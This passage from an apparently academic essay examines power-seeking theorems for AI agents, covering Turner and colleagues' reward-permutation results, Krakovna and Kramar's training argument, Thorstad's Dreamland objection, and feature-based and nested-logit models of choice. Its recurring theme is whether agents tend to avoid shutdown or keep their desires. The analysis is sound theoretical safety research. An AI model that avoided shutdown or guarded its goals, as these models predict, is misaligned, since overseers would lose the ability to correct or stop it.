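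### Counting reassigned rewards

Symmetry arguments of this kind entered the literature through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to obtain rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that moves between finitely many states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximises total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

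The symmetry results start from any reward function. We list every way of reassigning its rewards to the states and count how many reassignments make each action optimal. One action "tends to" be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments favour the first as favour the second. This definition does not use a probability distribution over rewards.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values the three endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

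| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six assignments favour survival. Any three different values would give the same count, because each ending gets the highest value in two of the six assignments, and two of the three endings require staying alive.

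The general theorem compares the sets of futures that two actions make available. Turner and colleagues describe each future by how often the agent visits each state. One action's set contains a copy of another's if swapping certain pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger set. The same swap turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach the states in question only by taking one of the two actions.

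Exact copies are rare in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a further result for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend not to end up in any given state where they would remain forever, if other such states are available. Shutdown is often modelled as a state the agent cannot leave, so the authors conclude that these agents tend to avoid it. They caution that their results cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments and don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

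Turner and colleagues prove a lemma that connects counts of reassignments to probabilities. If reassigning the rewards leaves a probability distribution unchanged, an action that tends to be optimal by this count is also at least as likely as its rival to be optimal. They mention independent and identically distributed rewards as an example, but the lemma requires only exchangeability.

A state's power is the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from it, across the distribution of reward functions. Optimal agents do not always move towards states with more power. In one small environment, where rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. Yet the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

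Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting method to agents that don't choose optimally. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards used to train it, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose n permutations each turn every setting that leads to set A into a setting that leads to set B, and no two permutations ever produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. A procedure that always takes the same action is not retargetable, and a learning algorithm that is too weak to discover the outcomes in B can't be retargeted to them.

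### Do permuted values tell us anything about a real agent?

Thorstad objects that these results are "motivationally inert". He considers an agent that values eight states at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), where the first state is shutdown. Swapping the 3 and the final 1 would make the agent avoid shutdown. But the agent acts on the values it has, so it will shut itself down.

Thorstad suggests that defenders of the theorems have nearby possible agents in mind. On this reading, an agent that favours shutdown does so by luck, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the permuted sets of values. If we trained many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that permuted values may not be close alternatives. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed.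 If we add blackmail and murder to the list of options, the person would prefer a crime under most permutations, but is hardly more likely to commit one. He expects that a superintelligent system with reasonable, if imperfect, training would be similarly unlikely to have its values rearranged.

The objection is decisive for an agent whose values we know. But the theorems can also describe the beliefs of an observer who doesn't know the agent's values. If the observer's probabilities are exchangeable, the count of permutations directly supports a claim about what the agent will probably do, without assuming that the agent could easily have been different. The disagreement is then about whether exchangeable probabilities are reasonable for a trained agent. Turner and colleagues concede that some reassignments may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify good rewards,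 but they add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to specify.

A defender can also restrict the permutations to situations that training did not cover. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the set of reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Rewards for states the agent never visited do not affect whether that behaviour was optimal, so permuting them produces other reward functions in the same set. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue.

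Shutdown provides its reward only once, while the agent can return to certain other states repeatedly. If rewards are never negative and the agent gives enough weight to the future, it will choose shutdown only if shutdown has a higher reward than each of those states. Swapping shutdown's reward with the reward of any one of them makes continuing better. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or 90% if there are nine. The result assumes that training gives the agent a goal, that this goal is chosen at random from the compatible set, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

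This answers part of Thorstad's objection. Training may fix an agent's attitude to robbing old ladies while leaving its attitude to unfamiliar outcomes open. But the permutations still treat all unfamiliar outcomes alike, as if nothing the agent learned in training carried over to them. Krakovna and Kramar's own example suggests that some of that learning does carry over. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The new levels were unfamiliar, but the agent responded to a property they shared with the old ones. If we had drawn the rewards of the unfamiliar states exchangeably, we would have had no reason to expect the agent to prefer the end of the level to anywhere else.

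### How much exchangeability assumes

An exchangeable draw gives every outcome's value the same variance and every pair of values the same covariance. Suppose the values are jointly normal with variance σ² and the same correlation ρ, less than one, between every pair. The difference between the expected utilities of acts A and B then has variance

(1 − ρ) · σ² · Σ [P_A(x) − P_B(x)]²

The probabilities of each act's outcomes add up to one, so anything that raises all the values by the same amount cancels out of the difference between two acts' expected values. Compared with independent values, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of that difference by 1 − ρ. It multiplies the covariance between any two such differences by the same factor, so it changes their scale but not the probability that a given act is best. Gallow's result that a random agent favours acts that leave less to chance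 therefore holds for every exchangeable normal draw with ρ below one, as do the figures of 38%, 33% and 29% in his illustration.

For normal draws, giving up independence while keeping exchangeability changes none of the predictions, but they can change when some pairs of outcomes are more closely related than others. Features usually create such differences, as in the earlier paperclips and forest example. Tarsney adopts exchangeability to avoid favouring some outcomes over others, but it also commits the observer to treating every resemblance between outcomes as irrelevant to what the agent wants.

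## What changes when values are drawn over features?

When values are drawn over features, the values of outcomes are usually neither exchangeable, as Tarsney requires, nor independent, as Gallow requires, so Gallow's propositions do not cover this case. The calculations below replace his independent values with u(x) = w·φ(x) and show whether and how each result changes.

### Expected features

Under a feature-based draw, an act's expected utility depends only on the average features of its outcomes. Write φ(A) for the expected features of act A, meaning the average of its outcomes' feature lists, weighted by their probabilities. Then

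EU(A) = Σ P_A(x) · [w·φ(x)] = w·φ(A), where φ(A) = Σ P_A(x) · φ(x)

Suppose an act leads with equal probability to an outcome with features (3, 2) and one with features (1, 0). The act's expected features are (2, 1), and an agent with weights (0.5, −1) gives it an expected utility of zero. An act with thousands of possible outcomes also reduces to a single point in this way.

The distinction between small-world and grand-world decisions matters less when values are drawn over features, because even in a grand-world decision, different acts can lead to outcomes with the same features. The agent is then indifferent between those outcomes. In Gallow's pi example, the agent can dislike the interruption only if the list of features includes a suitable one, such as time spent away from the calculation.

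### Comparing two acts

Proposition 3, by which random desires are as likely to favour act A over act B as the reverse, survives with a different condition. The difference between the two expected utilities is

Z = EU(A) − EU(B) = w·[φ(A) − φ(B)]

Sign symmetry, meaning that w and −w are equally likely, is again enough to make Z as likely to be positive as negative. The weights don't have to be independent of one another. For example, agents that like paperclips might tend to dislike forests, as long as it is equally common to dislike paperclips and like forests.

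However, the symmetry must hold for all the weights together. Suppose the weights are (1, 0), (−1, 1) or (0, −1), with equal probability. Each weight on its own is symmetric about zero, since it is equally likely to be 1, 0 or −1. But if A's expected features exceed B's by (2, 1), Z is 2, −1 and −1 in the three cases, so A is better only a third of the time.

For each act to be better with probability exactly one half, the acts must also differ in their expected features. Acts with the same expected features always tie, because Z is zero whatever the weights. When the expected features differ and the weights have a continuous joint distribution, a tie has probability zero. If desires are instead drawn independently over outcomes, a tie has probability zero for any two acts with different lotteries, whereas an agent whose values are drawn over features can be indifferent between acts with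 very different consequences.

Even with more than two acts to choose from, no act is more likely than not to be the unique best, because this follows from the result about pairs.

### Spread and correlation

In Proposition 4, an act is more likely to be best if it leaves less to chance, because its expected utility then varies more widely. The general formula for this variance, when values may depend on one another, has a term for every pair of outcomes:

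Var(EU(A)) = Σ Σ P_A(x) · P_A(y) · Cov(u(x), u(y))

Let K be the covariance matrix, a table of these covariances with one row and one column per outcome. The variance is P_A′KP_A, where P_A is the column of the act's probabilities and P_A′ is the same list as a row. The standard deviation √(P_A′KP_A) replaces Gallow's σ‖P_A‖. If the values are independent with variance σ², K has σ² along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the standard deviation reduces to his formula.

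If the weights are independent with variance one, the entries of K are the overlaps φ(x)·φ(y), and the double sum simplifies to φ(A)·φ(A). The standard deviation is then the length of the list φ(A), meaning its distance from zero when we plot it as a point.

Drawing values over features changes which acts have a wide spread of expected utility. Suppose there is one feature, and an act could lead to any of a million equally likely outcomes, all with a feature value of +1. The act's magnitude ‖P_A‖ is only 0.001, but the standard deviation of its expected utility is 1, the same as for an act that leads to one such outcome with certainty. An act with an even chance of +1 or −1 has a magnitude of 0.71 and a standard deviation of zero. Uncertainty about things that don't affect any feature doesn't change the standard deviation.

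An act's expected utility can now vary widely without the act having any chance of being best, because the expected utilities of different acts are correlated. For acts A and B, the covariance is φ(A)·φ(B). If three acts have values of 3, 2 and −3 on a single feature, the second act's expected utility has a standard deviation of 2, but either the first or the third act always has a higher expected utility.

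A weaker version of the bias against chance survives. Suppose that, whatever the weights, at least one rival to act A has an expected utility of zero or more. If A is then given a 50% chance of producing an outcome with no features instead of its usual results, its expected utility halves, so it can be best only under weights that would have made it best anyway.

### Acts that are never best

Gallow's Proposition 5 shows that each of n acts in a grand-world decision is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. No such bound holds when values are drawn over features.

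To see why, plot each act at its expected features. The convex hull of a set of points contains all the weighted averages of those points. On paper, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around pins at the points. Suppose φ(B) lies in the convex hull of the other acts' expected features, so that

φ(B) = λ₁φ(A₁) + λ₂φ(A₂) + …

where the λs are positive or zero and add up to one. Multiplying both sides by w shows that EU(B) is the same weighted average of the other acts' expected utilities. An average can't exceed the highest of the numbers it averages, so B is never better than all its rivals.

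If φ(B) lies strictly inside the hull, B cannot tie for best unless every weight is zero. We can move a little from φ(B) in the direction of w without leaving the hull. The new point has a higher expected utility than B, and some rival does at least as well as that point. Tarsney uses the same step in the interiority result for sets of lotteries. A point on an edge of the hull, between two corners, can tie for best only if both corners are exactly equally good under the weights, which has probability zero when the weights are continuous.

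Proposition 2 fails for the same reason, since no choice of weights makes an act inside the hull the unique best.

In *Random expected utility* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer prove a general theorem characterising agents who draw a utility function at random and then maximise expected utility. One of the characterising properties is that such agents have zero probability of choosing a lottery that is not an extreme point of the menu (a corner of its convex hull). The theorem also covers draws with independent values. Gallow's lower bound is consistent with the theorem because every act in a grand-world decision is a corner. Each act gives probability to outcomes that the other acts cannot produce, so no average of the other lotteries can reproduce it.

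Three such lotteries form a triangle. Replacing each lottery with its expected features can flatten the triangle, and with a single feature it always does, because all three points lie on a line. If the points are all different, one act is between the other two and has no chance of being chosen. On a menu of ten acts with ten different values of one feature, the acts with the highest and lowest values are each best with probability 50%, and the other eight are never best. Under Gallow's assumptions, each of those eight would have at least a 0.2% chance of being best.

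The same contrast appears in economists' models of consumer demand. *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model* (Berry and Pakes, 2007) compares buyers who care only about products' characteristics with buyers who also have an independent taste for each product. In the simplest case of the characteristics-only model, buyers differ only in how much they dislike paying. A product then sells only to buyers whose dislike lies between two limits, one set by cheaper rivals and the other by more expensive ones. If the lower limit exceeds the upper, nobody buys the product.

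Suppose three phones cost 1, 2 and 3 and have qualities of 1, 1.4 and 3. A buyer's utility is the quality minus α times the price. The middle phone beats the cheap one only if α is below 0.4, and it beats the expensive one only if α is above 1.6. Both can't hold, so nobody buys the middle phone, although it has higher quality than the cheap one and a lower price than the expensive one. This result relies on the observer knowing that buyers like quality. If desires were sign-symmetric, some agents would dislike quality and enjoy high prices, and a few of those would choose the middle phone. Knowing the direction of a desire can therefore rule out acts that the hull alone does not.

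An observer can use the hull to check a list of features. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"*, show that the other conditions in their theorem don't imply extremeness, and note that experiments can test extremeness directly. If an agent repeatedly chooses an act inside the hull, either the list omits something the agent cares about or the agent isn't maximising expected utility.

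### The cone of weights behind each choice

Each corner of the hull is best for some set of weights, and its probability of being chosen is the probability of that set. If the set contains a weight vector w, it also contains every positive multiple of w, since rescaling utilities doesn't affect choices. This makes the set a cone, which with two features is a wedge with its tip at zero.

Suppose the weights are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance. All directions of w are then equally likely, so a corner's probability is the angle of its cone divided by 360°. The edges of the cone are perpendicular to the two sides of the hull that meet at the corner. If these sides form an angle θ inside the hull, the cone has an angle of 180° − θ, and

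Probability that the act is best = (180° − θ) / 360°

An agent is therefore more likely to choose outcomes at sharper corners. Suppose it can leave things as they are (0, 0), make paperclips (1, 0) or plant a forest (0, 1). These points form a triangle with an angle of 90° at the first and 45° at each of the others, so the agent chooses them with probabilities 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. The 25% also follows directly, because the agent leaves things as they are only if it dislikes both paperclips and forests, which has probability 1/4.

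With three acts the rule works for any number of features, because three points always lie in a plane. It also explains why Gallow's probabilities for three acts fall between 25% and 50%. If the expected utilities are independent and normal, we can give each act a feature that no other act has and place the act on its own axis, at a distance from zero equal to the standard deviation of its expected utility. The axes are perpendicular, and a triangle with one corner on each has only acute angles. In Gallow's illustration the angles are about 43°, 62° and 75°, which gives his probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

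When acts share features, the triangle can have an obtuse angle. An act at a 150° corner is best only 8% of the time, and this probability falls to zero as the triangle flattens. If some weights vary more than others, we stretch each axis by the standard deviation of its weight before measuring the angles. Stretching changes the angles, and therefore the probabilities, but it never turns a corner into an inside point.

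Moving or shrinking the whole figure doesn't change its angles, so uncertainty that affects all the acts equally doesn't change which of them is best. Gul and Pesendorfer call this property linearity. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a power cut that would produce the same outcome whatever the agent chose. Every act's point moves nine-tenths of the way towards that outcome, but the angles stay the same.

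### One sure outcome against two uncertain acts

An example with three acts shows how much drawing values over features can differ from drawing them over outcomes. Acts A and C each spread their probability evenly over 100 worlds, while B leads to one world for certain. The worlds have a single feature, such as the change in the number of paperclips, measured on some scale. This feature is +1 in all of A's worlds, −1 in all of C's, and 0.5 in B's.

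If the worlds' values are independent and normal with variance one, the feature is irrelevant. The expected utilities of A and C each have a standard deviation of 0.1, and B's has a standard deviation of 1. The angle rule gives B a corner of about 8°.

| Act | Spread over | Feature value | Best, independent values | Best, feature-based draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 worlds | +1 | 26% | 50% |
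| B | 1 world | 0.5 | 48% | 0% |
| C | 100 worlds | −1 | 26% | 50% |

Under the feature-based draw, the three expected utilities are w, 0.5w and −w. A is best if w is positive and C is best if it is negative. The act with expected utility 0.5w is now always second, whereas before it was almost certain to be either best or worst.

B's chance of being best falls for two reasons. First, the standard deviations are now 1, 0.5 and 1, so B has the narrowest spread instead of the widest. With these spreads, B would still be best 28% of the time if the expected utilities were independent. Second, the expected utilities are correlated, which removes that remaining chance.

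Moving B's feature value to 1.5 would give B a probability of 50% and A none, so the result does not show a bias against certainty. The result also depends on the list of features being complete. Suppose B's world has a second feature of size h that the other worlds lack, and that its weight is as variable as the first feature's. B then becomes a corner of a triangle, and is best 4% of the time if h is 0.1, 18% if h is 0.5 and 27% if h is 1.

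### Keeping or changing desires

Under independent values, the sophisticated agent that will choose between prizes a and b keeps its desires with probability 2/3. The outcomes "kept, with a", "kept, with b" and "changed, with a" are equally likely to be the best, and the agent keeps its desires in two of the three.

Now suppose the value of an outcome is the value of the prize plus a value for keeping or changing desires. Write v_a and v_b for the first part, and k and c for the second. The agent changes its desires if

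v_a + c > max(v_a, v_b) + k, or equivalently c − k > max(0, v_b − v_a)

The agent changes its desires only if it prefers changing for its own sake, and by more than it would lose on the prize. If the four quantities are independent normal variables with the same mean and variance, the differences c − k and v_b − v_a are independent and have the same variance, so every direction in their plane is equally likely. The directions that satisfy both conditions cover 135° of 360°, so the agent changes its desires with probability 37.5% and keeps them with probability 62.5%.

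The drop from 66.7% comes from the shape of the triangle whose corners are the three outcomes. The triangle is equilateral when values are independent and right-angled when they are additive. The right angle is at "kept, with a" because that outcome has the same prize as one of the other outcomes and the same unchanged desires as the other. Its probability falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 3/8 each.

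If the two parts differ in variance, let r be the standard deviation of the prize part divided by that of the other part. Then

Probability of keeping desires = 1/2 + arctan(r) / 360°

where arctan(r) is in degrees. When r is close to zero, the agent cares almost entirely about whether it changes, and the figure approaches 50%. When r is very large, it cares almost entirely about the prize, and the figure approaches the 75% of the small-world version. Desire preservation is therefore still favoured, but its strength depends on how much the agent cares about its own desires compared with everything else. It can be stronger or weaker than in Gallow's model.

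A resolute agent could also plan to change its desires and take b. The four outcomes then form a rectangle. Because its corners are all right angles, the agent changes its desires half the time, whatever the value of r. Gallow's independent draw gave the same answer.

### When features interact

So far, a forest has added the same amount to an outcome's value however many paperclips there are. An agent might instead want forests only in a world full of paperclips. We can represent this by adding the product φ₁φ₂ as another feature with its own random weight. Utility is still a weighted sum, so all the results above still apply, but the points now have an extra dimension.

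Expected features then contain more information about a lottery. In the paperclips and forest example, let act M give an even chance of "both high" and "both low", and let N give an even chance of the two mixed outcomes. M, N and leaving everything unchanged all have expected features of (0, 0), so an additive agent is indifferent between them. The expected product is +1 for M, −1 for N and 0 for no change. An agent that likes the two quantities to match chooses M, and one that likes them to differ chooses N. No change always ranks between M and N, so it is never best.

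Interactions can also make an act that was inside the hull the best choice for some agents. In the example with one sure outcome, suppose we add the square of the feature to the list, so that an agent can care about extremes as well as direction. The expected features are then (1, 1) for A, (0.5, 0.25) for B and (−1, 1) for C, which makes B a corner. If the two weights are equally variable, B has a 23% probability of being best, mostly for agents that dislike extremes.

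Berry and Pakes mention an older family of models, dating back to Hotelling's work in 1929, in which every buyer has an ideal point and likes products less the further they are from it. Squaring the distance from an ideal point t gives a utility of −(x − t)² = −x² + 2tx − t². The last term can't affect a choice because it is the same for every outcome. The other two terms put a random weight on x and a fixed negative weight on x². If t is normal with mean zero and variance one, B is best whenever t lies between −0.25 and 0.75, which happens 37% of the time. B is also better than A in 77% of draws. Proposition 3 fails because these desires are not sign-symmetric, since the draw never produces an agent that wants to be as far as possible from some point.

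In the desire-preservation example, an interaction means that a prize's value to the agent depends on whether the agent's desires have changed. If each of the three outcomes also has an independent interaction term, as variable as each of the other two parts, the agent keeps its desires 64.5% of the time, between the 62.5% of the additive case and Gallow's 66.7%.

If the features include enough interactions, drawing values over features becomes the same as drawing them over outcomes. For example, when paperclips and forest can each be high or low, there are four outcomes. Four features can describe them: a constant, paperclips, forest, and the product of paperclips and forest, each multiplied by 1/2.

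| Outcome | Constant | Paperclips | Forest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Paperclips high, forest low | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Paperclips low, forest high | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| Both low | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

The rows are orthonormal, meaning that each row's overlap is 1 with itself and 0 with any other row. If the weights are independent with variance one, every value has variance one and no two values are correlated. If the weights are also normal, the values are jointly normal, so being uncorrelated makes them independent, and the draw is identical to the outcome-based one.

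The same argument works for any number of outcomes, as long as there are equally many orthonormal features. The weights must be normally distributed, unless each outcome has a feature that no other outcome shares. If the four weights above were each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, "both high" would have a value of 2 only when all four were +1, and the other three outcomes would then have a value of zero.

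The number of interactions needed to reproduce independent values grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 outcomes. An agent that cares about each feature and each pair of features has 55 weights, not counting the constant. To reproduce independent values, it would need another 968 weights for combinations of three or more features, and these would have to vary as much as the first 55. The attitude of an agent with independent values to any feature therefore depends on all the other features at once.

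### Features with a residual

Desires might depend partly on shared features and partly on something peculiar to each outcome. The mixed model adds an independent residual ε(x), the part of an outcome's value that its listed features do not explain:

u(x) = w·φ(x) + ε(x)

Berry and Pakes write their two models of demand as special cases of a similar formula, with a parameter that sets the size of the residual. When that parameter is zero, buyers care only about characteristics. They also note that a model with as many unobserved characteristics as products includes independent tastes for products as a special case.

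If the weights are independent with variance τ² and the residuals have variance σ², the variance of an act's expected utility is

Var(EU(A)) = τ² · [φ(A)·φ(A)] + σ² · ‖P_A‖²

Gallow's magnitude appears in the second term, where it measures how much of the residual remains after averaging. The first term does not shrink when an act spreads its probability over more outcomes, as long as its expected features stay the same.

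A feature that has little influence on the value of each outcome can therefore dominate choices between uncertain acts. Suppose the values have a total variance of 1, and a single feature explains 1% of it. For an outcome with a feature value of +1 or −1, the feature contributes a standard deviation of 0.1, and the residual contributes about 0.995. Now consider an act with many equally likely outcomes and an expected feature value of +1.

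| Equally likely outcomes | Feature part of expected utility | Residual part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 1 to 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 1 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00995 | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.000995 | 100 to 1 |

With 10,000 outcomes, the feature outweighs the residual by about ten to one. When two such acts differ by one unit in their expected features, the ratio falls to about seven to one because both acts have residuals. The residuals then reverse the choice based on the feature alone in fewer than 5% of draws.

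The acts must differ in their expected features, though. If each act's outcomes were a random mixture of +1 and −1, the feature values would average out too. With 10,000 outcomes per act, the expected features would typically be around 0.01 from zero, and the residual part would still be ten times larger than the feature part. The ratio also depends on how finely the observer divides outcomes. Splitting every outcome into 100 variants, each with its own independent residual, makes the residual part ten times smaller even though the situation hasn't changed. This doesn't happen if close variants have similar residuals, but then the residuals behave like more shared features.

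A residual works like a private feature, so even a tiny one gives every act in a grand-world decision some chance of being best. Berry and Pakes observe that models with an independent taste for each product never predict zero sales, while models without one can. As the residual shrinks, the probabilities approach those of the pure characteristics model.

A very small residual matters most when features leave options tied. Gul and Pesendorfer break ties by having the agent draw a second utility function, used only to choose among the options that are best under the first, and show that the resulting choice probabilities can jump. For example, let X and Y lead for certain to two outcomes with the same features, and let M be a coin toss between them. The second utility function never selects M, because M's utility is halfway between those of X and Y. If M also came with one extra paperclip,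 every agent that likes paperclips would choose it, and its probability would jump from zero to one half. With a small residual in place of the second utility function, the probability would rise steeply but continuously as the number of extra paperclips grew from zero.

The menu with one sure outcome covers the whole range between the two draws. The share in the table below is the fraction of the variance that the feature explains in worlds with a value of +1 or −1.

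| Share explained by the feature | Probability that the sure act B is best |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% |

B's chances fall slowly because B leads to a single world, so none of its residual averages out. The choice between A and C is far more sensitive to the feature. When the feature's share is 1%, the feature alone would correctly determine that choice about 80% of the time, although B's chances have hardly changed.

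Berry and Pakes hope that their two models bound the effects of unobserved differences between products. The sure act fits that pattern, but an intermediate model can give a result outside the range set by the two extremes. In the desire-preservation example, if the prize part has three times the variance of the part for keeping or changing desires, the agent keeps its desires with the same probability, 66.7%, under the additive draw and under independent values. Adding a residual with the same variance as the smaller part to the additive draw raises that probability to 67.1%.

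Choice data may not easily show where an agent lies on this range. Berry and Pakes simulated buyers who cared only about characteristics and fitted a model that allowed a residual of adjustable size. The fitted model approximated the true one acceptably for some ways of generating the data but not for others.

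## Does a larger set of options still attract the agent when the options are alike?

Several of the results so far favour acts that keep more options open, on the assumption that each additional option is another chance of finding something the agent wants. That assumption is reasonable if the options' values are independent, but an option that closely resembles the others may add very little.

### Dreamland

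According to Turner and colleagues' theorem, agents tend to favour actions that make more futures available. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state the agent can't leave. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but can never leave the network. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent's alternatives are two rooms with a few states each.

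If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every future available in either room. By the theorem, at least as many reassignments of rewards then favour Dreamland over a given room as favour the room. The reasoning used to predict that agents would avoid shutdown therefore also implies that they will enter Dreamland and count sheep forever.

A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. The rooms contain three states where an agent could stay indefinitely, and a patient agent heads for whichever state has the highest reward. If the rewards are exchangeable and a single shutdown state is added to these three, it is the best of the four with probability 25%. If a Dreamland of 97 states is added instead, it contains the best of the 100 with probability 97%.

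Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept the prediction, the danger is easy to remedy, because designers could teach artificial agents about Dreamland. If they reject it, they will presumably say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. But if agents treat Dreamland much as they would treat a single shutdown state, the number of states in each part of the model is little help in predicting what they will choose. The original argument used that number to infer that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

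The theorem is still true despite the reply. It counts reward functions, including ones that give one sheep-counting state a reward of 10 and the next a reward of 0. Anyone who expects an agent to value similar states similarly must consider those functions improbable, so the probabilities they assign are no longer exchangeable. In the simplified version, if all 97 states in Dreamland must have the same reward, there are only four separate values to draw. Dreamland is then best with probability 1/4, the same as for the shutdown state it replaced.

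In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that the reply requires a substantive account of how agents evaluate states, and that most of the theorem's results are then unavailable. This seems right about the theorem, but a defender could still count *kinds* of future. An active agent might be able to bring about futures that differ in many ways it could care about, whereas Dreamland offers only one kind. The defender would have to show that the futures outside Dreamland do differ in such ways. If the three states in the rooms were as alike as the sheep-counting states, an agent would enter Dreamland half the time.

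### Red buses and blue buses

Economists and psychologists met the same problem when studying everyday choices. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a fixed strength, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the available options. The odds between any two options then stay the same when others become available. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that the model gives two similar options too high a combined probability, as McFadden (1976) describes the objection in *Quantal Choice Analysis*.

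The standard example, described in Bierlaire's lecture slides on transport modelling, *Nested logit*, is a city where the car and the bus take equally long and each attracts half the travellers. The city then paints some of its buses red and the others blue. If the model treats the two colours as separate options, the odds between the car and each kind of bus remain even, so each of the three gets 1/3. The model therefore predicts that painting the buses raises public transport's share from 50% to about 67%. A more sensible prediction is that the car keeps 1/2 and each colour gets 1/4.

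Bierlaire's calculation uses the logit model, in which an option's utility is a known part V plus a random part. The random parts are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, a skewed bell-shaped curve. The probability of choosing option i is then

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + …]

The error comes from treating the red and blue buses as no more alike than a bus and a car, although the two buses share their fare, comfort and convenience. It doesn't depend on the particular curve, because any exchangeable draw without ties would give each of the three options a probability of 1/3 when their known parts are equal.

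Changing the options' strengths doesn't solve the problem either. In McFadden's version, people choose between two bicycles that differ only in colour and a pony. They choose evenly within any pair, but when all three are available they pick the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. A model that predicts choices only from one number per option can't fit both patterns, because it would have to give the pony a higher number than either bicycle to explain the choices among three, but give all three the same number to explain the choices within pairs. McFadden concludes that a useful model must account for similarity as well as average desirability.

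### Letting similar options share a value

The nested logit model handles similarity by putting options into groups, called nests. It splits the random part of each utility in two:

u(x) = V(x) + ε_group + ε_x

Both kinds of bus share the group part, which covers things like fare and comfort. Each option has its own second part. When a traveller compares the two buses, the group part cancels out, so only the second parts affect the choice.

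The traveller in effect compares the car with the better of the two buses. A second bus raises the expected value of the better bus, but by less if the buses are more alike. Bierlaire measures this with a ratio, here called λ, which lies between 0 and 1. If two buses have correlation ρ, then λ = √(1 − ρ). When all the known parts are equal,

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

If the two buses are uncorrelated, λ is 1 and the traveller takes the car with probability 1/3. As the correlation approaches 1, λ approaches 0 and this probability approaches 1/2. For k buses, we replace the 2 in the formula with k. The table gives the probability that the traveller takes a bus.

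| Number of buses | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.99 | Identical in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 59% | 52% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 67% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 80% | 50% |

Researchers can estimate λ from choices. Bierlaire fits both models to 2,544 choices among air itineraries, with the two kinds of one-stop itinerary in the same nest. The estimated λ of about 0.55 implies a correlation of about 0.7 between their values, and a statistical test rejects the model with independent values.

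The bottom rows of the table show that nests only slow the effect of adding options. Even at a correlation of 0.99, a million buses attract 80% of travellers, and with enough buses the share would approach 100%. The extreme value distribution has no upper limit, so with enough options one of them is almost certain to have a very high separate part. A large enough Dreamland would therefore attract nearly every agent, even if its states were almost perfectly correlated in value. If the separate parts had an upper limit, the attraction would eventually level off.

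Berry and Pakes criticise models with an independent taste for each product because, in such models, every consumer's utility grows without bound as the number of products increases, whatever the products are like. If a firm adds exact copies of an existing product, some buyers will still pay extra for the copy. Similarly, an agent with an independent desire for each outcome would give something up for one more room in which to count sheep, even if the room were just like the others.

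In their pure characteristics model, utility depends only on features. If nobody cares about colour, the red and blue buses always have the same utility, so the car keeps half the travellers and the buses share the other half. A new product's benefit to a buyer is limited by how far its features are from those of existing products. As products fill up the range of possible features, the benefit of adding another falls to zero, often at an exponential rate.

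Suppose an agent's utility is w times a single feature, where w is normal with mean zero and variance one. If the agent can choose a feature value of +1 or −1, it picks the one it prefers and gets a utility of |w|, which averages about 0.80. A thousand more options between −1 and +1 would not raise that average. An option at 1.1 would raise it by only 0.04, because the half of agents with negative w would still choose −1 and the others would gain a tenth of w. If each option's utility were instead an independent normal draw with mean zero and variance one, the expected utility of the best option would rise from 0.56 with two options to 1.54 with ten and 3.24 with a thousand.

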